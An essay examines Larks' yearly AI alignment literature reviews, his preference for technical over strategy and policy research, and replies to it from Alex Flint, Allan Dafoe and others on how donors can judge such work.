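# Larks' preference for technical AI alignment research over strategy and policy papers

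## Larks' reviews and the case for technical papers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. In the mid-2010s a few charities and university institutes worked on it, largely with donated money, but donors had little information to help them choose between these groups. From 2016 to 2021 someone writing under the name Larks tried to provide that information in a long yearly review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. Throughout the series Larks valued technical papers more than most strategy papers, and doubted that pushing for AI policy would help.

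### How the reviews worked

Larks set out to judge what each organisation had produced in a year and compare that with its budget, which gives a rough idea of how much research a donor's money buys. He likened this to the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of a securities analyst assessing possible investments. He thought his background in institutional investment was perhaps why he cared so much about past results. In his view, many funders looked for one brilliant person to back, and he worried that this rewarded good talkers and the funders' friends. Larks accepted that judging by track record is hard on new organisations, and thought people who knew a new group personally should fund it first, much as startups raise money from insiders before they sell shares to the public.

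Larks admitted in the first review that the analogy had one large flaw. GiveWell can estimate years of life saved and an analyst can look up profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the risk from AI. So he read the papers and used his judgement. He mostly left out conferences and public outreach, partly because he could not tell who deserved credit for the growing interest in AI safety. He also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work was the way to do it. Part of his preference for technical research was therefore built into his method before he compared any papers.

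A small strategy group could still compare well with a larger technical one when the comparison accounts for their budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical work on the foundations of safe AI, spent about $1.75 million in 2016. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose AI work is largely about strategy, spent about $117,000 in 2017, which Larks found shockingly low given how much it had published.

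The reviews were popular early on. The EA Newsletter reported in one New Year issue that the 2017 review was the most upvoted post the Forum had ever had.

### The kinds of work

Most of the argument depends on a few categories. *Object-level research* is work on the alignment problem itself: theorems, algorithms and experiments. One example is MIRI's *Logical Induction*, which Larks admired in 2016. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, by running a kind of betting market on them. *Strategy research* is about how AI development may unfold and what people should do about it, including which problems matter most. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities are one example. *Governance research* is about the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how AI is built and used. A 2021 study of the US government's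 existing legal powers over AI development falls into this category. A *meta organisation* funds or supports researchers instead of doing the research. Examples are the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to individuals and small projects, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university groups.

Some papers fit more than one of these categories. Larks labelled papers with informal hashtags, and in 2021 he gave the strategy tag to *Truthful AI*, which discusses both how to build AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods and who should enforce such a standard. He usually used the words "technical", "strategic" and "policy", and at least in 2016, he used "technical papers" to mean mainly mathematics.

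### Theorems that add up, and work that would have happened anyway

Larks gave his first reasons in the 2016 review. He wrote that technical papers are a credible sign of quality to both donors and mainstream machine-learning researchers. They also build on one another, since a new theorem usually doesn't replace the old ones and later researchers can use them all. He contrasted this with overview papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems that gives newcomers somewhere to start. Overviews are useful, but people stop recommending an old one when a better one appears.

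That passage compares theorems with introductions, and many introductions to the field, including *Concrete Problems*, are about technical problems. A strategy paper that reports a finding can add to earlier findings just as a theorem does. In 2021 Larks reviewed a forecast that Lukas Finnveden had made by extrapolating language models' test scores, and remarked that the result was close to that of Ajeya Cotra's much longer report on AI timelines, although the methods were different. A reader learns more from two independent estimates that agree than from either one alone.

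Technical papers also go out of date. In 2016 Larks spent little time on one MIRI paper about logical uncertainty because MIRI had told him that *Logical Induction*, from the same year, had basically superseded it. He liked another, which formalised the argument that very different AI systems would all seek resources, but he did not expect anyone to build on its deliberately simple model. A theorem stays true after researchers abandon its approach, but it is no longer much use, and approaches in this field have not lasted long. One researcher looking back in 2023 wrote that the active research agendas had changed completely in five years. Additivity is therefore a good reason to prefer results to summaries, but a weaker reason to prefer technical results to strategic ones.

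The other consideration from 2016 was replaceability, or how likely it was that someone else would have done the work anyway. Larks gave a paper less credit if AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written it. MIRI's research on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner should think about itself and other reasoners, did very well on this test, because hardly anyone outside the safety field would have done it, and few within the field but outside MIRI. When MIRI announced that year that it would spend more time on machine learning, Larks thought this might be a mistake, since mainstream researchers could more easily do that kind of work, though he conceded that they mostly hadn't.

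So replaceability counts against much technical research. Larks explained in the later reviews that making present-day systems safer gives quick feedback, but companies and ordinary academics have their own reasons to do it. He gave self-driving cars as an example of where safety results would come anyway. Reasoning directly about superintelligent AI is harder to replace, but a donor who funds it has to trust theory that no experiment has tested.

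In 2019 Larks applied the same consideration to strategy research. He suspected that, to some extent, people who are interested in the field or technically involved in it would write this research regardless of funding. His general rule for technical work concerned a different group, researchers who do not care about safety. Very few of them write papers on how humanity should handle superintelligence, so by that standard strategy research is quite hard to replace. It is replaceable only if one also counts the work that people in the safety field would do unpaid or in their spare time. Larks had already made this stricter comparison for MIRI, so he did not invent it for strategy research, but he did not apply it to technical work in general.

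He offered the point as a suspicion and gave no figures for it. Some of the works he reviewed support it, and others count against it. In 2021 he covered a set of scenarios by Andrew Critch, who also publishes mathematical work, about how competition among AI companies could end in disaster. Paul Christiano, a leading technical researcher, wrote a similar story that year. Technical people produce this sort of work on the side. Cotra's report is harder to imagine as a side project, since it came from the staff of a large foundation and Larks found it too detailed to summarise properly. It is also harder to imagine that of the survey that the small research group AI Impacts helped to run, which collected forecasts from hundreds of AI researchers.

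### The research flywheel

In the 2018 review, Larks explained more fully how he thought the field could succeed. Researchers identify interesting problems, which draws in new people who cannot resist working on them. Researchers then solve some of the problems, which gives the field credibility and prestige and draws in more people, and the cycle repeats. This "research flywheel" is attractive because the same work advances the science and enlarges the field. By 2021 Larks had added that the flywheel was meant to lead a growing share of AI researchers to care about safety and choose safer techniques voluntarily, without any need for politicians or voters. He named China as a weak spot.

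Larks observed that strategy pieces played no part in the cycle. He had found them helpful in earlier years, but fewer now changed his views, so he generally valued them less. He made some allowance for writing that argues for the field's importance, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

That allowance is larger than it looks, because *Superintelligence* is mostly strategy research by the definition above, and it recruited people to the field. Technical work, on the other hand, can't recruit anyone if it is unpublished, though it may still matter a great deal. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks took the reasons for secrecy seriously, but he feared that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to potential recruits.

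Larks' remark about changing his views also needs care, because it describes only one reader. By 2018 he had spent three years reading nearly everything the field published, so an argument that was stale to him could be new to a graduate student or a civil servant. He noticed the same staleness in technical writing, saying in 2018 that *Embedded Agency*, MIRI's illustrated explanation of its research problems, would contain little that was new to anyone who had worked through the earlier papers. Perhaps he had found that expositions on any subject teach experts very little.

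Larks expected strategy papers to be less valuable than technical ones, but a good one could change his mind, and he kept finding some he liked. In 2019 he called Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* excellent and tagged it as strategy. The paper models whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely. In 2021 he praised *Future Proof*, a set of recommendations to the British government on extreme risks, as more realistic about how change happens than many earlier policy documents. He was less enthusiastic about a study that year of the failed 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons, and was not sure anyone could learn much from it.

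From 2019 Larks also admitted that, as a non-expert, he found "wordy" papers much easier to judge than the technical ones he valued more.

### The exception for technical strategy

Larks' doubts about strategic writing did not apply to *technical strategy*, meaning arguments about which technical approach to alignment is more promising. His example was the choice between CIRL and Amplification. He made this exception from the start, in 2018, and repeated it in every later review.

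Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats a person and an AI system as partners in a game. Only the person knows the goal, so the system has to infer it from what the person does. Amplification, which Christiano proposed, starts with a human who answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and giving these to copies of an AI model. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, then give the human copies of that better model and repeat the process.

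The 2018 review includes a good example of the genre, a written exchange about Amplification between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Yudkowsky objected that most ways of combining many models would fail to preserve alignment, so a small flaw would grow with each round. He thought some problems need long sequential thought that extra helpers cannot supply. He also expected Amplification to be too slow because it needs so much human input. If he was right, years of work on it would be wasted, so a donor would have good reason to fund arguments like his.

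Larks did not explain the exception, and his reasons for discounting strategy do not obviously support it. People already working in the field write technical strategy, so the suspicion that strategy work appears without special funding applies to it more strongly than to, say, a survey of AI researchers. Technical strategy arguments also lose their interest once the approaches they compare fall out of use. The most natural defence is that technical strategy directly changes what researchers do next, but some ordinary strategy research does too. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive in ten years rather than fifty should affect which technical problems people take up.

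### Alex Flint's response

The most detailed reply to this part of the reviews is Alex Flint's *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. Flint wrote that he most wanted to fund technical work that really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI, a quality he called "depth". He agreed with Larks that published strategy research rarely has it, and he largely shared Larks' view of policy work.

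Flint thought the flywheel was "completely wrong" as a theory of success, though he was impressed that anyone had stated one clearly enough to criticise. He argued that more researchers and more papers would by default make deep work harder. He compared the field to a software project, where each added line of code tends to make it harder to build anything reliable, and to a company that gets less of its important work done as it hires more people. In his experience, most people cannot ignore a mess growing around them. He accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted growth to be a by-product of the search for depth.

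Larks' reviews give some support for this. From 2018 he complained that better funding and a better reputation had attracted a lot of weak research, including many papers whose whole message was that machine learning should be used to learn ethics, and that peer review did little to stop it. His complaints are evidence that growth brings in weak research, but not that weak research prevents good researchers from doing good work. For that claim, Flint relied on analogies and his own experience of companies and codebases.

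A commenter whom Flint addressed as Linda doubted that the company was a good comparison. Someone at MIRI had told her that he read almost none of other people's work, in which case it hardly matters how much of it is bad. She blamed the lack of depth on the academic pressure to publish constantly. She did share one of Flint's worries, that people who join because AI safety has become fashionable might take over the field and change its direction. Flint replied that he was happy to help anybody who wanted to work on the problem, whatever their skill, and narrowed his objection to growth through incentives. He argued that prestige attracts people who do not much care about the problem and tempts those who do to chase prestige instead. Linda answered that some people with the right motives will only join once the work is socially acceptable, so prestige could help the field as well as harm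 it.

The narrower claim still weakens Larks' case, because the second step of his model relies on prestige. If Flint is right, a technical paper deserves little credit for the people it attracts and has to be judged on what it contributes to understanding. Many technical papers would fail that test, as Flint recognised when he said that the papers in the review probably varied hugely in depth.

Another commenter defended strategy research as a way to get an overview of the whole field, which is hard to do while working on one part of it. Flint replied that he did consider strategy research important and had found some early pieces by Bostrom and Yudkowsky extremely useful. But most of what he read did not enlighten him, and he supposed that truly useful strategy research is "ultra difficult".

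This diagnosis differs from Larks' and leads to different advice. If strategy research were low in value because its main insights had already been found, a donor should fund less of it. But if it is very hard and occasionally worth a great deal, the average paper is a poor guide to its value, and the donor should look for the few people who can do it well. Larks' method was not well suited to finding those people, because he compared organisations by their output over a year and distrusted bets on individual talent.

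### The end of the series

In *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks (2022) announced on 30 August that he would write no more reviews because they took a great deal of time and he now had many conflicts of interest. He had warned readers of the 2021 review to assume that he might have a conflict with any organisation in it. He had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

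The remaining reason was that large donors now funded the field, chiefly Open Philanthropy and the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. If a small donor supports an organisation that these funders also support, the funders can give it that much less, so the choice of organisation hardly matters. If the funders have turned an organisation down, a small donor who disagrees is probably mistaken. And if they have never heard of it, Larks wrote, he probably could not help either. One commenter suggested that the reviews might now do most good by changing the large funders' minds.

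When Larks posted the same notice on LessWrong, in *Larks's shortform*, one reader replied that he had never cared about the donation advice and had used the reviews to catch up on research he had missed. He had also told beginners to pick a dozen papers from each. Another said he had informally committed to taking over and asked when the next review was due, which was mid-December, in time for the American giving season. In a later comment, Larks said the series had been a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that it had never been clear to him how many people it helped.

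None of these reasons concerned the merits of technical and strategic research. Larks has since proposed a governance plan of his own, under which all the leading AI companies would train and test new models on a single schedule and would need approval, with market access as the incentive to comply. He could propose this and still think donors should mostly fund technical work, so the plan is not evidence that he has changed his mind.

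The closest successors to Larks' reviews are the "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety, which began in 2023. The first listed every research agenda its compilers could find, with rough guesses at staff and funding. They said that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations. They called 2023 the year of governance and advocacy but left governance out because, they said, such work gets attention anyway. Arb Research produced the third review in 2025, a structured list of about 800 links, and spent roughly two hours on each entry. It is meant to help researchers get oriented and find each other, and it also omits policy and strategy.

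## Whether a donor can judge technical work more easily than strategy work

Larks was not an AI researcher. He wrote the reviews around a day job, for donors who mostly knew less about the field than he did. If people in their position cannot tell good technical work from bad, they will find it hard to act on a preference for it. Larks makes three different claims in the reviews about whether they can.

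From 2017 on, Larks wrote that he focused on papers partly because they are much easier to measure than outreach. In 2019 he noted that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute, had held workshops and spoken to the British parliament, but he was not sure how to value any of it. Focusing on papers for this reason does not favor technical research over strategy papers, since a donor can read both. It only disadvantages groups that mainly do other work, which governance researchers often complain about.

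Larks wrote in his 2016 review that technical papers are a credible signal of quality to donors and mainstream machine-learning researchers. In 2019 he described "somewhat of a paradox": as a non-expert, he found "wordy" pieces much easier to understand and evaluate, although he thought technical ones were much more valuable. He repeated this in the later reviews.

These two claims conflict if a donor has to understand a paper to learn anything from it. But a signal is credible when it is hard to fake, and a donor who can't follow a proof may still know that few people could have written it. This only works if somebody competent has checked the proof, because a donor who can't follow it can't tell whether it is right.

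A careful outsider can follow the argument of a strategy paper and notice a missing step, but usually can't find out whether the conclusion is true, because it concerns events that are years away or may never happen. So "wordy" papers are easier to read and criticise, but that doesn't make them easy to evaluate.

### What Larks could follow

In 2016 Larks said that he had not really followed the maths in one of MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty. A year later he wrote that a paper by Vanessa Kosoy on the same subject seemed impressive but that he didn't really understand it. In both his 2019 and 2020 reviews he warned that he had generally not checked the proofs, and that he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. Few readers of mathematics check every proof, but his verdicts still rested on a good deal of trust.

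He also called two papers excellent even though they partly baffled him. In one, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn what people want and how they are biased at the same time. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general, because any behaviour fits any set of values if the biases can be anything. Shah's team got an agent to do it fairly well in a small simulated world, for reasons that Larks said he didn't really understand. In the other, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to stop an agent doing irreversible damage by making it consider a set of randomly generated goals as well as its own. Larks could not see how they had avoided a similar theoretical obstacle, but apparently they had.

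Larks also reviewed a 2021 paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on whether AI companies that cooperate on safety would break European competition law. He called this one excellent too, but he argued with it. He thought its detailed findings were gloomier than its optimistic conclusion, and he listed three options it had left out, one of which was for companies to avoid the EU.

He could argue with technical papers as well, usually about their assumptions. In 2017 he discussed a result by Andrew Critch about two parties with different beliefs who agree to share one AI system. Under an efficient deal, the system gives more and more weight to the party whose predictions turn out better. Larks objected that if he made such a deal, he would want the system to use its better knowledge on his behalf, not ignore him because he had been wrong. He could make that objection without checking the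 proof. A non-expert can often judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit the problem it is meant to solve, even if he has to take the proof on trust.

### MIRI as a test case

Larks' claim about signals works best for *Logical Induction*, which he called a very impressive paper. It describes a reasoner that sets prices for contracts that pay one dollar if a mathematical statement is true. Suppose the statement is that some digit of pi, far beyond any the reasoner has calculated, is a seven. If the reasoner has no quick way to find out, its price should settle near ten cents. The paper's main requirement is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. Many other desirable properties follow from this condition, and Larks found some of them surprising. He had worked in institutional investment, which probably helped,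 since the paper's central idea is a financial market.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy published a mixed verdict on MIRI, with many criticisms, and granted it $500,000. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one expert reviewer was impressed by *Logical Induction*. Larks, a donor who could not follow all of MIRI's mathematics, had picked out the same paper. This is only one case, and Larks was not a complete outsider, because he had been an intern at MIRI and had friends there.

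Even if a donor judged *Logical Induction* correctly, that did not show that MIRI's research would reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI research, put the chance that MIRI's work on agent design would be very helpful at about 10%. A donor could accept that estimate and still make a large grant, because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth paying for. The donor could also admire *Logical Induction*, since a theorem can be a real advance even if the research programme it belongs to will probably fail.

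Larks had a similar doubt in 2016. He was more confident that the work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, would be useful than MIRI's, because it addressed the problem more directly. MIRI's plan might prove unworkable if, for instance, the way to build general AI was just to add more layers to a neural network. He still favoured MIRI slightly, since nobody else would do its work. But how AI will be built is a question for strategy research that *Logical Induction* cannot answer, so a donor needs a view on strategy before judging how much a theorem is worth.

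In late 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, which left donors with little published work to judge it by. Larks pointed out that an organisation might publish nothing because its research is dangerous to share, but also because it has failed to produce anything or enjoys feeling that it has exciting secrets. He suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but he knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. In 2019, after many years of giving to MIRI, he wrote that he could not donate to it "in good faith".

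Some readers thought Larks was too strict. One, whose research MIRI funded, said that a donor can judge an organisation by its public output even if it withholds some results. That is true, but by then MIRI's public output was small for an organisation that spent about $6 million a year. Another reader doubted that openness had ever brought much scrutiny. Most of academia and industry had ignored MIRI's papers, and the few outsiders who engaged with them, such as Paul Christiano, mainly said they didn't see why the approach would work.

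In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding the work down. Most of its engineers left. Larks had given that research little credit, so his refusal to fund work he couldn't see looks sensible in hindsight. But he also gave little weight to MIRI's 2019 report that progress was slower than expected, because he thought such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation is. A reader objected at the time that salesmanship doesn't easily explain a gloomy report, and the reader was right. In this case MIRI's statement about its progress was more informative than the few technical results it still released.

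### Borrowing the judgement of experts

A non-expert donor could judge technical papers by how experts react to them. This would remove the paradox, because experts can evaluate the mathematics, but it is harder than it sounds in a small field.

Experts often keep their low opinions to themselves. Larks complained that the field met weak research with a "conspiracy of silence". Several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected thought work he admired was very bad, and he found their arguments persuasive. Much of the discussion also took place in private documents. Citations are public, and in 2020 Larks reported counts compiled by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel. But citations measure attention, and he had noted that poor papers cite well-known ones too.

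Evaluators' independence is another problem. Larks found the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI "painful to read", because he thought analysts should not live with the people they assess or date their coworkers. By 2021 he worried that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had taken its money or might want it.

When experts did speak publicly, Larks still trusted his own reading over theirs. Two academic philosophers, William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz, criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Schwarz had reviewed MIRI's paper for a journal that rejected it. Larks thought most of their objections missed the mark and counted this in MIRI's favour, though he accepted that MIRI had not properly understood the academic work it was attacking. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had accepted a related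 paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but Larks had read that paper in 2017 and found little new in it. He may have been right each time, and one would expect him to feel able to judge decision theory himself, since it relies more on words than most of the field.

### His verdicts on papers

Larks' general comments suggest that he rarely liked strategy papers, but he was kinder about individual ones. In 2019 he used the phrase "an excellent paper" nine times: for five of about 21 papers tagged with technical alignment subjects, two of the eight tagged as strategy, and two introductions or overviews. The rates for technical and strategy papers were therefore close. He didn't use the phrase for any of the nine papers tagged as politics. These numbers are small, and he chose what to read, but they don't show a low opinion of the strategy papers he picked.

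Neither of the two strategy papers is "wordy", since both are formal models. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety. Humanity's survival depends on whether that spending outpaces the dangers that consumption creates, and faster growth can help by shortening the risky period. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model a race to build general AI, in which a winner-takes-all contest attracts very few teams. Someone with a background in finance could probably follow these papers better than a proof in logic.

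Larks did not use the phrase in 2020. In 2021 he used it for three technical papers, for Hua and Belfield's paper, and for Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra proposed taking models that already seem able to do a task and getting them to do it the way people want, without making them more powerful. In one version, a model helps laymen match experts, and the experts then check the results. Larks tagged this as strategy, but it is an argument about which technical work to do, so it falls under his exception for technical strategy. That leaves Hua and Belfield's paper as the only ordinary prose work on strategy or policy to receive his highest praise in those three years. Perhaps he preferred formal or technical content, whatever the subject.

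Larks praised the realism of *Future Proof*, which advised the British government to appoint a chief risk officer and keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's history of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 nuclear plan, left him doubtful, partly because neither side may have been negotiating in earnest. He could follow both documents easily, but it was harder to judge whether a government would listen or whether a failed negotiation from 1946 has lessons for AI. He had no better evidence on those questions than any other informed reader.

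### Where he gave his money

Larks published his donation decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. In 2016 he chose MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). In 2017 he gave significant sums to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. GCRI and AI Impacts both did mainly strategy research, and he was impressed by how much they produced on very small budgets.

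At first, his later choices were more technical. In 2019 he planned to give again to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical group at Berkeley, and to Ought, which tested ways of splitting hard questions into parts that are easier to check. He also chose GCRI, although its output had fallen, and, for the first time, the LTFF. In 2020 he planned significant donations to CHAI and the LTFF, and probably one to BERI. In 2021 his first choice was the LTFF, followed by BERI. Neither does object-level research, and one reader asked which organisation he would pick among those that do.

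Larks' move towards meta organisations doesn't mean he had come to value technical work less. He explained in 2020 that more and more of the best research was happening at places like DeepMind and OpenAI, where a small donor's money would make little difference. The LTFF could find individuals and small projects that small donors would never hear of.

But Larks joked that a donor who finds it too hard to evaluate organisations now has to evaluate the organisations that evaluate them. He estimated that about 85% of the LTFF's money in 2021 went to grants he would have made himself, which is a kind of track record. He also relied on knowing two of its managers reasonably well, though he complained that in December its website listed no grant round after April. Giving to BERI required even more trust. It rarely refused the university groups it supported, so a donor was relying on those groups,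 which included CSER as well as CHAI. By the end he was relying largely on other people's judgement, though he had set out to rely on published results.

### When AI writes the papers

In 2016 a difficult theorem was good evidence to a donor that its authors were capable and understood their subject, but AI has since weakened that evidence. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, the committee limits authors to five submissions, makes the submissions public under the authors' names, and asks for a video in which an author explains the work.

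It is getting easier to check whether a proof is correct. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. If a proof were written for such a checker, someone like Larks would no longer have to take the derivation on trust, but he would still have to work out whether the theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems. In a 2019 paper, Michael Cohen and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions inside a sealed box and cares only about rewards it receives before the box opens, so it has no reason to seek power outside. Larks noted that this assumes the AI can't influence the world without detectably opening the box. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from that assumption, but not that anyone could build such a box.

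These tools help less with strategy papers. AI makes them easier to write too, and no program can verify a claim about how governments or companies will behave. For both kinds of work, a donor may have to go back to asking whether the authors understand what they wrote. A video helps with that, but it favours people who explain themselves well, and Larks had started using track records partly to avoid rewarding good talkers.

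## The case for strategy and governance research

The fullest cases for strategy and governance research were not replies to Larks. Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's programme on AI strategy, wrote a guide to careers in the field in 2017, which he has since marked as no longer endorsed. In *A Case for Strategy Research* (2019), Siebe Rozendal, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson argued for more research on how to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity with extinction or permanent ruin. They wrote it partly to explain why they needed a new organisation, Convergence Analysis. Allan Dafoe, who was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, explained in *AI Governance* (2020) how he thought governance research does good. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, gave his personal view in 2021. The direct replies to Larks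 came mostly in comments under the reviews, and the most detailed were from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER.

### Choosing what to work on

Rozendal and colleagues arrange research in levels. Once a community knows what it values, it can use strategy research to work out how best to achieve a broad goal, for instance how to divide money between different risks. Tactics research covers narrower questions, such as how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. People who skip the strategy level still have a strategy, but an unexamined one, such as habitually trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important, which can do harm.

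Technical researchers can make the same mistake, and an error about which problems matter wastes all the work that depends on it. Dafoe's essay suggests how large such an error could be. He writes that advanced AI might be a single system far more capable than any human, a varied population of systems and services, or a general-purpose technology like electricity. If the danger is one superhuman system, it makes sense to concentrate on technical safety and on the few groups likely to build it. But a general-purpose technology can do great harm without malfunctioning. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change, though it is hard to blame any one person or group. Solving alignment would not prevent that kind of harm, so a donor who puts alignment research first has already taken a position on a strategic question.

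Larks' exception for technical strategy gave him a partial answer. On the larger questions, he could say that strategists had already found most of what they would find. A commenter named Max similarly told Rozendal and colleagues that he thought this kind of research had already found almost all the important considerations it reliably could, and that they could prove him wrong by producing valuable work in the next few years.

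Convergence expects the total value of research at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while the questions are muddled, speeds up as each answer raises new questions, and slows again when the remaining problems are minor or intractable. At that point money should move down a level. Larks and Convergence could therefore agree on the model but disagree about how far along the curve strategy research was.

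Larks' 2018 review has some evidence that strategy research was not yet finished. Although strategy pieces generally disappointed him, he called one by Katja Grace of AI Impacts important. Grace went through 11 arguments that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump and found them generally unconvincing. Larks concluded that people should have more time to see human-level AI coming. That matters to technical researchers too, because with more warning they can test their methods on weaker systems first.

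### Getting developers to use a solution

A solution to alignment achieves little if the first company to build a dangerous system leaves it out, perhaps because it is expensive or slows the work down. Dafoe argues that developers who believe they are in a winner-takes-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety and on anything else people care about that hinders competitive performance, such as privacy.

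Larks saw a mild version of the adoption problem in 2018, when he reviewed *AI Safety Gridworlds*. DeepMind researchers had released a set of small simulated environments for testing whether an AI system avoids damaging side effects or lets people interrupt it. Larks called the paper excellent and hoped it would one day seem odd for an AI paper not to have a section on these tests. But he found that only one of the papers citing it over the following year had used the tests, even though the software was free.

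He expected the research flywheel to solve this in time, as safety-conscious employees, managers and specialist investors pushed companies towards safer techniques. He also doubted that competition would be as destructive as some researchers feared. In Andrew Critch's 2021 scenarios, competition forces companies to sacrifice alignment even though their AI systems started out aligned. Larks objected that competition normally benefits customers, that companies in a fiercely competitive market could not afford to fortify themselves against humanity, and that antagonising very rich customers would be a costly mistake. The best version of the argument he could construct relied on companies exploiting insecure property rights, and he joked that the solution to alignment would then be carbon taxes.

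That objection works better for an ordinary market than for a race with one prize. In such a race, a company might accept a risk of disaster because most of the harm would fall on other people. A carbon tax is also a policy, so if Larks' reconstruction of the argument is right, governments would have to supply the remedy.

Larks had a better reply in his comments on a study of the US government's legal powers over AI. He noted that the study dealt mostly with races between countries, whereas controlling very advanced AI would be a problem even under a single world government. If the race ended, researchers would still need to work out how to build a safe system.

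If success requires both a technical solution and developers willing to use it, the value of making one more likely depends on how likely the other is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding a solution in time is 20% and the chance that developers would then adopt it is 50%, so the overall chance of success is 10%. Raising the chance of adoption by ten points brings the total to 12%, while raising the chance of a solution by ten points brings it to 15%. If the same money buys either improvement, Larks' preference is correct in this example because a solution is less likely than adoption. With the numbers reversed, a donor should prefer governance.

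Technical and governance work can also substitute for each other, as Dafoe points out. A slower AI race gives safety researchers more time, and companies have less reason to skip a safety technique if it is cheaper.

### People as well as papers

Larks mostly counted papers, and acknowledged in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation* that this came at the expense of other work. Governance researchers think counting papers also leaves out most of what their research is meant to achieve.

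In Dafoe's account, research is useful if it helps people such as company heads, diplomats or AI researchers make good decisions when it eventually matters. On what he calls the *product model*, research helps by providing a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model because everyone knows in advance what a successful product would be. On the *field-building model*, research is valuable mostly because the people involved learn the subject, meet experts in neighbouring fields and gain the standing to be heard. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than the written product.

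Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He predicts that any plan written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which governments will negotiate, but that people who have tried to write one will be better prepared to write another when it is needed. He draws the same lesson from nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see the danger of an arms race, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious American proposal needed the technical ability of scientists like Robert Oppenheimer, and the negotiator Bernard Baruch then altered it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that governments need trusted experts on hand. This partly answers Larks' doubt that anyone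 could learn much from the failure of the Baruch Plan, because the lesson is worth knowing even if the plan had no chance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a more practical case directly to Larks, who had criticised CSER in 2016 for putting no research online in several years. He replied that he had been the centre's only employee until autumn 2015, working part-time on fundraising and planning. Its first researcher had been there for about a year when Larks wrote, which is not long to learn a new field and get a paper through peer review. He also urged donors to support GCRI, whose staff had given him and his colleagues useful advice and contacts and had helped bring new people into the field, work that GCRI's papers did not show.

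A donor has reason to be careful with this argument, though. Any organisation can claim that its real achievements are invisible, and a donor who accepts such claims will end up funding the most persuasive organisations, which Larks wanted to avoid. Dafoe's 80% is an estimate that isn't based on data. He also thinks that written work accounts for less than half the value of technical safety research, so by his figures, counting papers undervalues both kinds of work, but governance more. Larks' flywheel is also a theory of field-building, in which technical papers help bring people into the field.

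Dafoe thinks aiming for good research may still be the best way to build the field, just as governments award science grants on merit but justify the spending partly by the skilled people it produces. A donor who reads the papers carefully may therefore be using a reasonable proxy, at least for organisations old enough to have written some.

Dafoe's career fits his model. By the time the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast, he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The job put one of the field's founders inside a leading AI company, where he could advise on decisions directly, but it doesn't show that his research changed any of them.

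### Scarce because it is hard

Flynn called the most needed kind of strategy work "disentanglement research", which means working out what the questions are in an area that has no settled concepts or methods. He had tried it and failed, and had watched people he considered much more capable struggle with it. He compared the skill to an ear for languages, and knew no way to predict who had it except by seeing who had already succeeded. He expected each success to be very valuable because it would give dozens or hundreds of other people clear questions to work on.

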